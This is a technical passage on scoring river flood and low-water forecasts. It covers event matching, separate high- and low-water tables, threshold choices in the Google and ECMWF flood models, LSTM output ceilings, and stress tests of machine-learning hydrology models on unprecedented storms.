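A low hit rate is informative even without a count of false alarms. In the first study, NLinear, TSMixer and PatchTST had some of the smallest average errors at 28 days, between 0.185 and 0.193 feet, but predicted only 13–17% of the extreme days. The pre-trained model Timer predicted none at any station. Even with no false alarms, a model that misses five out of six extremes is too unreliable for warnings four weeks ahead.

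High hit rates are harder to interpret, but Chronos probably deserves its first place. Its MAE at 28 days was half that of the next best model, and errors can't stay that small if the forecasts are much too extreme. Any false alarms it raised were probably close to the threshold. No similar evidence supports the second, third and fourth places.

Even Chronos missed 29% of the extreme days, and at NESRS1 it missed 46%. Some of these misses may have been tiny. Chronos's MAE at NESRS1 was 0.071 feet, about 2 cm, and a forecast 1 cm below the threshold counts as a miss if the water ends up 1 cm above it. Rangaraj and colleagues conclude that all 17 models forecast extreme levels poorly, especially when the water changes abruptly. That seems right for most of them, but it is less clear for Chronos, because the two-by-two table counts near misses and serious ones alike. The clipped error at the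 threshold distinguishes them by measuring each miss in feet.

### Scoring each tail apart

Rescoring the models wouldn't require any new training if the original forecasts still exist. The team has published the code and data of the follow-up, so others could also produce the forecasts again. For each station and lead time, a tester would:

1. Take the 10th and 90th percentiles from the training period.
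2. Make one two-by-two table for high water and another for low water, and publish all four counts in each.
3. Compute the hit rate, false alarm rate, precision, frequency bias and SEDI from each table.
4. Do the same for persistence and for a calendar forecast, since a model that can't beat them adds nothing.
5. Count the separate wet and dry spells behind the extreme days, and use whole spells to estimate the uncertainty.

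High and low water need separate tables because the same model can behave very differently for each. Suppose a model's forecasts are always much too high. In a test of 211 days, 21 with high water and 21 with low, it might correctly predict 20 of the high days and none of the low days, while raising 80 false alarms of high water.

| | High water | Low water |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 20 | 0 |
| Misses | 1 | 21 |
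| False alarms | 80 | 0 |
| Correct negatives | 110 | 190 |
| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.20 | – |
| Frequency bias | 4.8 | 0 |
| SEDI | 0.74 | – |

The pooled hit rate is 20/42, or 0.48, which would have ranked this model fourth in the Everglades study. The separate tables show that the model is worthless for low water and forecasts high water almost five times as often as it occurs.

SEDI alone would not have revealed the second problem. It is 0.74 for high water because the model missed only one high day, and a hit rate close to 1 raises SEDI sharply. The frequency bias of 4.8 and the precision of 0.20 show the problem clearly, so a table of warning scores should include at least one of them next to SEDI.

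## Scoring whole floods and low-water periods

People who live beside a river want to know whether it will flood, how high the water will rise and when. Scores that compare forecast and observed levels hour by hour are a poor guide to how well a model predicts these things, because a small error in timing shows up as a large error in level. The alternative is to treat each flood or low-water period as one case and score the forecast of its height, timing and length separately.

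### A late flood counts as two mistakes

Suppose a river floods at 3 metres. Forecast A has the right peak six hours late, and forecast B has no flood at all.

| Hour | Observed (m) | Forecast A (m) | Error of A (m) | Forecast B (m) | Error of B (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | +2 | 1 | −1 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
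| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B scores better on both MAE (0.67 m, compared with 1.00 m for A) and RMSE (1.29 m against 1.53 m), although only A would have warned of the flood. Both measures penalize A at hour 12, when its predicted flood has not yet arrived, and again from hour 18, when the real flood has passed. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It also affects yes-or-no scores, since A has one miss and one false alarm while B has only the miss.

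A six-hour delay can still matter a great deal, because someone who planned to leave home at hour 15 would have been too late. A good test therefore reports the error as a delay.

### Matching forecast floods with observed ones

An event-based test has four steps:

1. Find the events in the observed series and in the forecast series separately, using the same threshold, minimum length and merging rule for both.
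2. Pair each observed event with a forecast event that overlaps it, or whose peak comes within a set time of the observed peak. Each event can belong to only one pair. If several would fit, take the closest.
3. Count the leftover observed events as misses and the leftover forecast events as false alarms.
4. For each pair, compute the errors in peak height, peak time, onset and duration as forecast minus observed.

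Forecast A then has one matched flood. Its height and duration are correct, but its onset and peak are both six hours late. Forecast B has one missed flood.

Many studies summarise the counts with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of hit rate and precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The F1 score always ranks models in the same order as the critical success index. It treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so readers also need the number of each.

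The time window should be no wider than the delay users can tolerate, perhaps a few hours on a mountain stream and two days on a large river. Wide windows also produce lucky matches. If a river floods five times a year on random dates, a forecast flood on a random date has about a 7% chance of falling within two days of a real one and about a 26% chance within ten days. Real floods cluster in the wet season, which raises these chances.

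On rivers with long, flat crests, a difference of 1 cm may move the time of the highest reading by a day, so onset is a better measure of timing than the peak.

Results mean little if a study doesn't give its matching rule. In *HydroFusion-LMF*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a model of daily river flow at Boluo in China on flows above the 90th percentile. They report an average peak timing error of 0.85 days, compared with 1.32 for the best rival model, and an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74. But they don't explain how they paired the peaks, how many floods the test included or whether the timing error includes missed floods.

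### Missed floods drop out of the peak errors

A missed flood has no forecast event, so it has no place in the average peak error of the matched floods. A model can therefore improve this average by missing the hardest floods. In this invented test, seven floods are moderate and three are severe:

| Model | Peak error, moderate floods | Peak error, severe floods | Mean error, matched floods | Mean error, all floods |
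|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 cm, all matched | 80 cm, all matched | 38 cm | 38 cm |
| Q | 25 cm, all matched | 150 cm, all missed | 25 cm | 62.5 cm |

Q is worse on every flood but looks better when each model is scored only on the floods it matched. For the last column, the tester takes the highest forecast level within the time window around each observed flood, even if it stayed below the threshold. Because that column selects cases by the observed level, it favors models that exaggerate floods and needs the number of false alarms beside it. A tester can also compare the two models on only the floods that both matched, where P's error is 20 cm and Q's is 25 cm.

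### High water in South Florida

The compound-flood study by You and colleagues (August 2026) reports both kinds of result. Compound floods have several causes at once, such as heavy rain and a high sea that slows drainage. The team's model first forecasts the water level at each gauge from that gauge's past levels, using an existing method called PatchTST. It then adds a limited correction based on rainfall, groundwater, neighbouring water levels, and pump and gate records.

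The data cover 2010 to 2023 and include 585–716 water level gauges, depending on the period. Each model received the previous 48 hours of data and forecast the next one, three, five or seven days. The team paired overlapping high-water episodes one to one, giving priority to the largest overlap. These are the seven-day results for five of the nine models. Levels are in the gauges' original units, probably feet.

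| Model | F1 | Onset error (hours) | Peak error | Duration error (hours) | MAE, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's model | 0.470 | 4.1 | 0.088 | 33.8 | 0.141 |
| PatchTST | 0.457 | 5.1 | 0.093 | 43.1 | 0.147 |
| TimesNet | 0.441 | 9.8 | 0.129 | 48.4 | 0.160 |
| FourierGNN | 0.385 | 4.4 | 0.124 | 35.8 | 0.168 |
| MTGNN | 0.363 | 5.5 | 0.141 | 39.5 | 0.199 |

The team's model did best on every measure at all four forecast lengths. At seven days, its MAE was only 4% lower than PatchTST's, but its duration error was 22% lower, a difference that would matter to someone planning how long to run pumps. Its F1 score fell from 0.833 at one day to 0.470 at seven. The paper doesn't count misses and false alarms separately, but if they were equally common, the model would have missed more than half the episodes at seven days.

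FourierGNN and MTGNN had the lowest F1 scores of the nine models, yet they came second and third on duration. This may be because they forecast duration well or because they matched mainly the easy episodes. You et al. warn that the onset, peak and duration errors cover only matched episodes and should be read together with F1.

The onset errors are surprisingly small, averaging 21 minutes for the team's model in one-day forecasts. The team matches episodes within each forecast period, so an episode already under way when the forecast begins is probably counted as starting in the first hour of both series, which gives an onset error of zero. If the water is already falling, the peak also comes in the first hour, when forecasts are most accurate. That might explain why the peak error at seven days is smaller than the MAE over all hours. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring new episodes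 separately from those already in progress.

### Counting readings instead of floods in Goslar

In the Goslar study by Dhankhar and colleagues, the 267 extreme cases are single 15-minute readings, not floods. Together they make up less than three days of a test that lasted almost six years, and several dozen of them could come from one storm.

A reading counts only if the level was above 40 cm and was rising or steady. A late forecast is too low while the water rises and too high while it falls, so this rule counts only the first of the two errors in the double penalty. It also leaves out false alarms on days when the stream stayed low, so the number of "too high" forecasts does not include every false alarm.

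The study's detailed results allow a comparison with persistence:

| Lead time | Radar model, within 10 cm | Persistence, within 10 cm | Radar model, too low | Persistence, too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 221 | 213 | 32 | 40 |
| 4 hours | 184 | 172 | 51 | 67 |
| 8 hours | 136 | 116 | 93 | 121 |
| 12 hours | 99 | 82 | 139 | 160 |

The radar model is slightly better than persistence at every lead time. The paper's main table makes the gap look much larger, because it shows persistence with only 2 readings within 10 cm at 8 and 12 hours. In the detailed results, those figures belong to another model, which predicted the level directly from radar images, so the main table appears to have its rows mixed up.

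### Google's flood model and the choice of threshold

Google's model forecasts river discharge around the world and supplies public warnings in more than 80 countries. In 2024, *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* reported that the model's forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, the same-day estimates of the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). Ungauged means the model had no discharge records from the river.

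The study scored floods by return period, mainly from one to ten years. In its preprint, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), a forecast counted as a hit if the modelled and observed flows crossed their respective thresholds within two days of each other. The team calculated the threshold for modelled flow from the model's simulated floods and the threshold for observed flow from the gauge record.

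Suppose the 10-year flood is 500 cubic metres per second in the gauge record but 400 in the model's simulations. If the model forecasts 420 and the river reaches 520, the forecast counts as a hit, although it is 100 too low. Counting it as a hit makes sense for a service that knows its model runs low and adjusts its alarm level to match. But if the model forecasts 450 and the river reaches 450, the perfect forecast counts as a false alarm.

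Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the model's same-day estimates with thresholds from the observations alone, and required the forecast and observed floods to fall on the same day. They pooled the floods from all 5,065 gauged basins:

| Return period | Missed floods, original rules | False warnings, original rules | Missed floods, strict rules | False warnings, strict rules |
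|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50 years | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 years | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

False warnings are given as a share of all warnings. Even under the original rules, the model missed two-thirds of the 10-year floods.

When Li and colleagues kept the original thresholds but required predicted and observed floods to fall on the same day, instead of within two days of each other, the median F1 score across gauges for 5-year floods fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20. They argue that a two-day window is too long for an estimate of current conditions, because nobody can prepare for a flood that happened two days ago.

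The same-day rule is probably too strict. If a flood crosses the threshold just before midnight but the forecast has it crossing just after, the rule would count both a miss and a false alarm. ECMWF also points out that weather data use UTC days while many gauges use local ones, so the same event can appear on neighbouring dates. A one-day window would be a sensible compromise for daily data, with hourly data used for small, fast rivers.

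Google's model still did better than GloFAS with either kind of threshold. Li and colleagues object that many flood services rely on local models, which often outperform global ones, so beating GloFAS doesn't show that a model is ready for use. The 100-year results are also less certain than the others, because only about 260 basins had such a flood.

The second version of the model has no published event scores of this kind. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) tested it on more than 1,200 basins from 2016 to 2023 in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. Where the model had trained on past data from the same gauge, its median NSE was 0.83 for the current day and 0.64 seven days ahead. Its six-day forecasts were about as good on NSE as the first version's same-day estimates. Without local training data, the gain in lead time was only one day.

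Much of the improvement came from adding GraphCast's weather forecasts. They made the timing of the forecast flow more accurate but reduced its variability, which could mean lower forecast flood peaks. In the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, the reviewer Wenzhong Li and a commenter, Oliver Konold, asked for results on peaks and flood events. Without those results, a higher NSE doesn't show that the new version forecasts floods better.

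### AIFL and the "zero false alarms"

ECMWF scored its own river model, AIFL, with both kinds of threshold. The test covered 2,003 gauges from January 2021 to September 2024, used one-day-ahead weather forecasts and required matches on the same day.

| Return period | Hit rate, separate thresholds | Precision, separate thresholds | Hit rate, observed thresholds | Precision, observed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
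| 1.5 years | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 20 years | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 50 years | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A single set of counts can't give both a precision of 1.00 and a hit rate of zero. If AIFL had no hits, its precision would be zero, or undefined if it raised no alarms. The figures may be medians across gauges, but the paper doesn't say so. Most gauges have at most one 10-year flood in less than four years, so their hit rate is either 0 or 1, and the median would be zero even if AIFL caught 49% of the floods. Adding up the hits, misses and false alarms from all gauges before computing the scores would avoid this problem.

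The effect of the thresholds is also puzzling. AIFL's own 10-year thresholds are on average about 10% lower than the observed ones. Raising a threshold can only remove alarms, so switching to the observed thresholds should lower the hit rate. In the table, it rises from 0 to 0.25. Different sets of gauges might explain this, but until ECMWF publishes the counts, the table is weak evidence for either high or low precision.

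ECMWF's web summary says that AIFL had no false alarms at any return period up to 50 years, but the paper gives a false alarm ratio of 14–16% for floods with return periods of up to five years, even with separate thresholds. The paper also says in its conclusion that AIFL identified a third of 50-year floods, but its table gives a hit rate of zero.

A flood at Straimont in Belgium in January 2024 shows how much the threshold matters. The web summary calls it a 20-year flood, which is correct by AIFL's own thresholds, but it was only about a 5-year flood by the gauge record. The river peaked at about 57 cubic metres per second, and AIFL's early forecasts gave a useful warning six days ahead, with a peak of about 50. Forecasts issued from 1 to 3 January then put the flow on 4 January at about 70, but the river had already fallen to 53 by then. An event-based test would count this flood as a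 hit and record the slow recession in the forecasts as an error in duration.

### Low water lasts longer than most forecasts

These tests all cover only flood events, but event scores matter just as much for low water. A flood may pass in two days, while a low-water period can last from July to October. Between rains, groundwater feeds the river and the level falls slowly along a fairly regular curve, called a recession. Forecasting next week's level is therefore often easy, and a useful model has to beat a simple continuation of that curve. It is harder to forecast the rain that ends the low water, which may be weeks away.

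Slow changes turn small errors in level into long errors in time:

$$\text{timing error} \approx \frac{\text{level error}}{\text{rate of change}}$$

If a river falls by 2 cm a day, a forecast that is 6 cm too high will cross the low-water threshold three days late. In a flood that rises by 40 cm an hour, the same error would put the forecast onset only nine minutes early. A good model can therefore have an onset error of several days at low water, so the onset error should appear next to the error in level.

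In the next example, barges have to carry less when the level is below 150 cm. The figures are weekly averages.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (cm) | 160 | 145 | 135 | 125 | 120 | 130 | 145 | 160 |
| Forecast (cm) | 170 | 155 | 145 | 130 | 120 | 140 | 155 | 165 |

The MAE is 7.5 cm and the lowest level is exactly right, but a shipping company would have planned badly:

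| Measure | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | 120 cm | 120 cm |
| Time below 150 cm | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Accumulated deficit | 100 cm-weeks | 65 cm-weeks |
| Onset | Week 2 | Week 3 |
| Recovery | Week 8 | Week 7 |

The accumulated deficit adds up how far the level $h_i$ was below the threshold $t$ in each period:

$$D = \sum_i \max(t - h_i,\, 0)$$

It does not depend on the datum, and for shipping it can be converted into lost cargo. If a barge makes one trip a week and loses 10 tonnes of cargo for each missing centimetre, it loses 1,000 tonnes over the period. The forecast implied a loss of only 650 tonnes.

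Low-water periods need wider matching windows than floods, often several weeks. The merging rule also matters, because a thunderstorm may lift the river above the threshold for two days in the middle of a drought.

A six-week low-water period is longer than a 14-day forecast, but the tester can compare the forecast and observed number of days below the threshold within those 14 days, and the deficit over the same days. Forecasts issued before low water begins need separate results from those issued during it, when the main question is when the river will recover. If the river has not recovered by the end of the forecast, the tester knows only that recovery comes later. The tester can handle such cases by scoring the time to recovery up to a fixed limit, as in the study of when rivers reach flood levels.

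For ensembles, evaluators should compute each measure for every member before averaging. Suppose one member forecasts 120 cm in week 4 and 150 cm in week 6, while another forecasts the reverse. Both have a minimum of 120 cm, but their average never falls below 135 cm. Averaging the members first also makes flood peaks too low.

### Gates, pumps and forecasts that change the outcome

In canals, reservoirs and many wetlands, low water depends partly on operators, who can hold the level up by closing a gate or lower it within hours by pumping. In the South Florida study, forecasts of high water got worse when You and colleagues removed the pump and gate records from the model's input. Their model used only past operations, and they mention planned operations as a possible addition.

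A tester can run the model twice, once with the operating plan known when the forecast was issued and once with what the operators actually did. The first run measures the accuracy of the forecasts users would have received. If the second run is much more accurate, better information about operations would help more than a better model of the water.

A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a dam operator releases more water because of a forecast of very low water, the level may never cross the threshold, and the forecast will count as a false alarm. The tester can find such cases in the operator's log and should list them separately, because removing them would hide real false alarms and leaving them in would penalize useful forecasts.

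### Logarithms work for discharge but not for levels

Hydrologists often test low flows by transforming the discharge before they compute an error such as the RMSE or NSE. The logarithm makes equal ratios count equally, and the inverse, 1/discharge, gives the lowest flows the most weight. Suppose a forecast is 20% too low in a flood and 20% too high in a drought:

| | Flood | Drought |
|---|---|---|
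| Observed discharge (m³/s) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Forecast discharge (m³/s) | 800 | 12 |
| Squared error | 40,000 | 4 |
| Squared error of the logarithms | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Squared error of the inverses | 0.00000006 | 0.00028 |

Without a transform, the flood counts 10,000 times as much as the drought. With logarithms, the two count by similar amounts, and with inverses, the drought counts about 4,400 times as much as the flood. Neither transform works when the river runs dry, because zero has no logarithm and no inverse. Hydrologists usually add a small constant, such as a hundredth of the mean discharge, to every value, but the score then depends on that constant.

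For water levels, the datum has the same effect as such a constant. If the observed level is 1.0 metre and the forecast is 1.2 metres, their logarithms differ by 0.18. If the datum is 10 metres lower, the levels become 11.0 and 11.2 metres, and the difference falls to 0.018. A logarithmic score is meant to emphasise errors at low water, but with a very low datum it gives nearly equal weight to high and low water. If the datum is high, some levels may be negative and have no logarithm.

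Measuring the level from the point where flow stops would give the logarithm a physical meaning, but that point moves when the river bed changes. If the gauge has a reliable rating curve for low flows, the tester can convert levels to discharge before taking the logarithm. Otherwise, the clipped error below a low-water threshold is simpler and does not depend on the datum.

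## Testing a model on levels beyond its training data

A model's scores on past floods and droughts are weak evidence of how well it will predict the next record, especially if the test period did not contain one. A tester can also keep large floods out of the training data and test the model on them, feed it more rain than has ever been recorded, or compare it with a physics-based model on the same extreme event. Each method has a serious weakness, so it helps to use more than one.

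Most of the evidence comes from models that compute discharge from measured weather, so the errors below do not include errors in rain forecasts. The studies often give discharge in millimetres per day, which is the daily volume of water divided by the area of the basin. In a basin of 100 square kilometres, 73 mm per day is about 84 cubic metres per second.

### Keeping large floods out of the training data

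The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the largest flood of each year and estimate its return period.
2. Train the model only on years whose largest flood stayed below a threshold, such as the 5-year flood.
3. Discard a buffer between training and test years, at least as long as the stretch of past data that the model reads as input.
4. Test the model on the years with larger floods, and score the peaks above the threshold separately.

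*Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design for river models. It tested a common belief among hydrologists that machine-learning models fail outside their training data while models based on physical understanding remain reliable. The study compared four models on 498 American river basins. The first was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes weather data day by day and retains information from earlier days. The second was an LSTM that cannot create or destroy water. The other two were the Sacramento model, a simple model of water in the soil, and the US government's National Water Model.

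| Model | NSE, flood years | Bias of the highest 2% of flows, normal training | Bias of the highest 2% of flows, large floods withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| Sacramento | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

The LSTM had the smallest bias in both tests, and forcing it to conserve water made it worse. But the last two columns cover different years, because the normal test also included years without large floods. Frame and colleagues could not recalibrate the National Water Model, so its change of 7 percentage points was not caused by withholding floods and gives a rough idea of how much the difference in years matters. The LSTM's bias grew by 10 points and the Sacramento model's by 16, which suggests that withholding the large floods hurt the Sacramento model more. The National Water Model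 had an advantage because its developers had calibrated it on 2009–2013, which lies inside the test period.

In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 531 basins. They compared an LSTM with HBV, a simple model that passes water through a few connected stores, and with a hybrid in which a neural network sets HBV's parameters. The LSTM had the best median NSE over the test years (0.75), followed by the hybrid (0.71) and HBV (0.64).

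This lead disappeared for the largest floods. At return periods above 50 years, the typical error in the peak was close to 60% for all three models. The team trained each network five times from different random starting points and compared the LSTM with the hybrid in the three classes above 25 years. The hybrid had the lower median error seven times, the LSTM had it three times, and they tied four times. The differences between the two models were smaller than the differences between training runs, so these results are not good evidence that either model is better.

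One of the three weaknesses of this kind of test is that it uses a lot of data. The buffers alone took up 5,136 of the 18,054 years of record. At a single gauge with 20 years of data, too little may be left to train on.

Holding back the largest floods from training also means testing a different model from the one that will go into service. Any flood agency would include the largest floods it has measured when training its final model, so the test result is probably too pessimistic.

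The test may be too easy in another respect, because both teams set the threshold separately for each basin but trained their LSTMs on all the basins together. A 50-year flood in a dry basin can be smaller, in millimetres per day, than an ordinary flood in a wet one, so the training data may include many larger floods from other basins. To test performance beyond all the training data, the tester should report results separately for floods larger than any in the training set.

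### Why an LSTM levels off

In the experiment by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, the LSTM never predicted more than 78.9 mm per day in any basin. The way the network computes its output limited its predictions to 83.9 mm per day, however much rain fell.

An LSTM stores its memory in a set of numbers called cell states. For each unit of the network, the cell state $c_t$ on day $t$ is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

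where $g_t$ is new information from the day's weather. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory remains. Both lie between 0 and 1. The unit then passes on the value

$$h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

where the output gate $o_t$ also lies between 0 and 1. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero, but flattens out and never reaches 1 or −1. However large the cell state grows, $h_t$ therefore stays between −1 and 1.

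The usual last step is a linear layer, which multiplies each unit's value $h_j$ by a fixed weight $w_j$ and adds a constant $w_0$. Developers normally scale the training data first, so the result has to be multiplied by the standard deviation $s$ of the training data and added to their mean $m$. The output is highest when every unit with a positive weight is at 1 and every unit with a negative weight is at −1:

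$$\hat{y}_{\max} = m + s\Big(w_0 + \sum_j |w_j|\Big)$$

The same formula with a minus sign in front of the sum gives a floor. Suppose an LSTM forecasts water levels and its training levels have a mean of 2.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If $w_0$ is 0.2 and the absolute weights add up to 8, the ceiling is 2.0 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 8) = 6.1 metres and the floor is 2.0 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 8) = −1.9 metres. If a dyke at the gauge is 6.5 metres high, this model can never forecast that the river will overtop it.

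Anyone with access to the weights can do this calculation in a minute, before running any tests. The formula applies to networks with one linear output layer that forecast the level itself. If the network forecasts the change from the latest reading, as the radar model in Goslar does, the limit applies to the size of the rise.

The ceiling on a model's predictions can be lower than the largest floods in its training data. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss river basins without withholding any data. The largest flood in the training data reached 183 mm per day, but the ceiling was 73 mm. Only 66 days, about 0.01% of the total, were above that ceiling. The team could not establish why the network failed to fit them. One likely reason is that a few floods have little influence on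 the squared error compared with hundreds of thousands of ordinary days.

### Raising the rain step by step

Baste and colleagues then tested how the network responds to more rain than it had ever received. A tester can do the same with any model that uses rain as an input:

1. Choose real storms from the test period, some on wet ground and some on dry.
2. Replace the rain with larger amounts in steps, for example the 50-, 100- and 300-year rainfall from the national weather service. Leave all other inputs alone.
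3. Run the model at each step and record the peak and the total volume of water.
4. Divide the extra runoff by the extra rain. The result should not be negative or greater than 1, and it should usually stay level or rise as the ground fills with water.

The Swiss test used 201 very wet days in 25 basins. For each basin, the team looked at the storm with the strongest response. From the 50-year to the 300-year one-day storm, the rain increased by 43% on average, the LSTM's flow by 25%, and the flow in a hybrid model like the one in the American study by 48%. The gap was widest in the three storms that produced the most runoff, where 39% more rain raised the LSTM's flow by only 6% and the hybrid's by 51%.

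The highest flow the LSTM produced was 60 mm per day, in a storm of 304 mm. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not produce a higher flow. The practical limit was therefore well below the calculated ceiling of 73 mm. In one-day storms, many units stayed far from saturation because the input gate kept out most of the new rain or the forget gate discarded much of the memory. At Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland, the maximum number of saturated units was 48 of 64 in both the 50-year and 300-year storms.

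Larger networks and more data help, but only partly:

| Training data | Units | Largest flood in the training data (mm/day) | Calculated ceiling (mm/day) | Highest simulated flow (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 64 | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| Switzerland | 256 | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| Switzerland and US | 64 | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| Switzerland and US | 256 | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Penalizing the largest errors more heavily during training raised the original network's ceiling to 110 mm, but its predicted flow in the Magliaso-Ponte storm rose only from 60 to 63 mm. The formula for the ceiling can therefore prove that a model cannot forecast a certain flood, but not that it can.

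An ordinary test would have favoured the LSTM. Its median NSE was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the hybrid, and it also had the lower RMSE on the 201 wet days with the observed rain. This largely explains why the studies seem to disagree. Even large floods stay below the LSTM's ceiling in most basins, so an LSTM can do well on average over hundreds of basins. The ceiling matters in the few basins with very high flows. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found a group of these in the rainy Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better on floods above the 100-year level. Seven of the ten basins there with the highest errors had floods above the LSTM's ceiling.

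The studies disagree on how much a physical structure helps. Requiring the LSTM to conserve water made it worse in the test by Frame and colleagues, while the hybrid model's water stores gave it a more plausible response in Switzerland. Baste and colleagues conclude that conserving water is not enough by itself.

The main weakness of this method is that there are no measurements to check the predictions against. The hybrid's response looks more realistic, but its flow grows roughly in proportion to the rain because its designers built it that way. Real storms also bring changes in temperature, cloud and wind, so changing only the rain creates weather that may never occur. Baste and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the rain only on days that were already very wet.

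For water levels, a flattening response can be correct. On a rating curve with an exponent of 1.67, doubling the discharge raises the water's height above the zero-flow level by only 51%, and by less once the river leaves its banks. The tester should therefore check the response in discharge if possible, or compare the levels with those from a hydraulic model of the channel and floodplain.

### HydroTuring

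In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) turned such experiments into 37 public pass-or-fail tests, called probes. Each probe generates artificial weather, runs the model on it, and checks whether the model obeys a physical rule. For example, the river cannot respond to rain that has not fallen yet.

The team ran 32 models, including a released LSTM from the same line as Google's flood model. The LSTM outputs only river flow, so only 11 of the probes applied to it. It passed five and failed six.

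In one of the failed probes, the program multiplies the largest storm in the artificial record by 2, 5 and 10. The model passes if at least 10% of the added rain reaches the river. At ten times the original storm, only 35 of the 526 mm added reached it (7%). In a simple reference model that conserves water exactly, between 56% and 100% of the added rain did.

The team also tested the probe on a deliberately broken model that can never produce more than 25 mm of runoff a day. The probe detected the fault with six of ten sets of artificial weather and missed it with the other four, so it uses three sets, and a model must pass all three. A tester who increases the rain in only one storm could easily miss such a limit.

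These inputs may not be a fair test. The added 526 mm implies that the original storm was about 58 mm and the largest version about 585 mm, almost twice the 300-year storm at Magliaso-Ponte. The river basin is also invented. The program could not supply everything the LSTM needs, so the team derived radiation and air pressure from the other inputs and set many basin characteristics to the average of the training data. The HydroTuring team acknowledges that it can't always distinguish a violation of physics from the effect of inputs far outside a model's training data.

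Some failures are less serious than others. The LSTM's runoff fell by 0.088 mm for each extra millimetre of evaporative demand in warmer air, just short of the required 0.10. Another probe gave the LSTM hourly weather. It has no input for the length of a time step, so it treated every hour as a day. That is a good reason not to run it on hourly data, but it has little bearing on how the model handles a flood.

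The failure in extreme rain is harder to excuse. The invented soil can hold only 320 mm, so it cannot absorb the 491 mm that never reached the river. The LSTM probably had no information about this exact limit, but very few real basins could absorb that much either. The Swiss experiment found the same flattening with real basins and much more realistic storms. Together, these results are good evidence that this kind of network can underestimate unprecedented floods. They don't show how large the error would be in a particular river, because the released network ran without the rest of Google's forecasting system.

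Models based on physical processes passed 76% of the probes that could be run on them, and the AI-based models passed 74%, so a basis in physical processes does not automatically make a model safer. A fairer version of the rain test for a particular river would use data from that river's basin, increase the rain in smaller steps, and identify the amount of rain at which the model's response begins to flatten.

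### Comparing with a physics-based model on the same flood

Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017 with far more water than most local models had ever simulated. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (Li, Kiaghadi and Dawson, 2020) uses this flood to compare an LSTM with GSSHA, a physics-based model developed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. Both models computed the flow of Brays Bayou from measured rainfall. The LSTM's peak flow was 15.6% too low, and GSSHA's was 82.0% too high.

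The team trained the LSTM on nine years of data but calibrated GSSHA on a single flood that peaked at 83 cubic metres per second. Harvey peaked above 900. They adjusted only the channel's roughness and left out the part of the model that lets rain soak into the ground. They say a fuller calibration would have taken too much computing time. The comparison therefore shows how badly a physics-based model can do when calibrated on one moderate flood, but it doesn't show how well GSSHA could have done with a fuller calibration.

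Two models that look equally good in an ordinary year can perform very differently in a record flood. A second LSTM in the same study used 153 rain gauges instead of the ten best ones. In 2016, the year used to tune them, the two networks had almost the same NSE, 0.938 and 0.947. In 2017, which included Harvey, the NSE was 0.666 for the network with 153 gauges and 0.942 for the one with ten. Without Harvey, the 2017 scores were closer, at 0.864 and 0.906.

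A fair comparison uses the same rain and calibration years for both models and checks both against the measured peak. A hypothetical event has no measured peak, so the physics-based model provides only a second estimate. A large difference between the two estimates is a reason to find out which assumption causes it.

Building physical laws into a model can also make its predictions worse when its inputs are wrong. In two of the largest floods in the study by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, both in Oregon, more water flowed down the river than was measured as rain. Either the gauges missed some rain or melting snow added to the flood. A model that conserves water cannot make up for missing rain, but an LSTM can learn to correct measurements that are regularly too low.

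### An hourly model for the whole United States

In the largest recent comparison, *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation...* (September 2026), Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues built a hybrid model that covers more than 800,000 stretches of river. Neural networks set the parameters of an HBV model, which computes runoff, and of equations that move the water downstream. All the parts are trained together on measured river flow.

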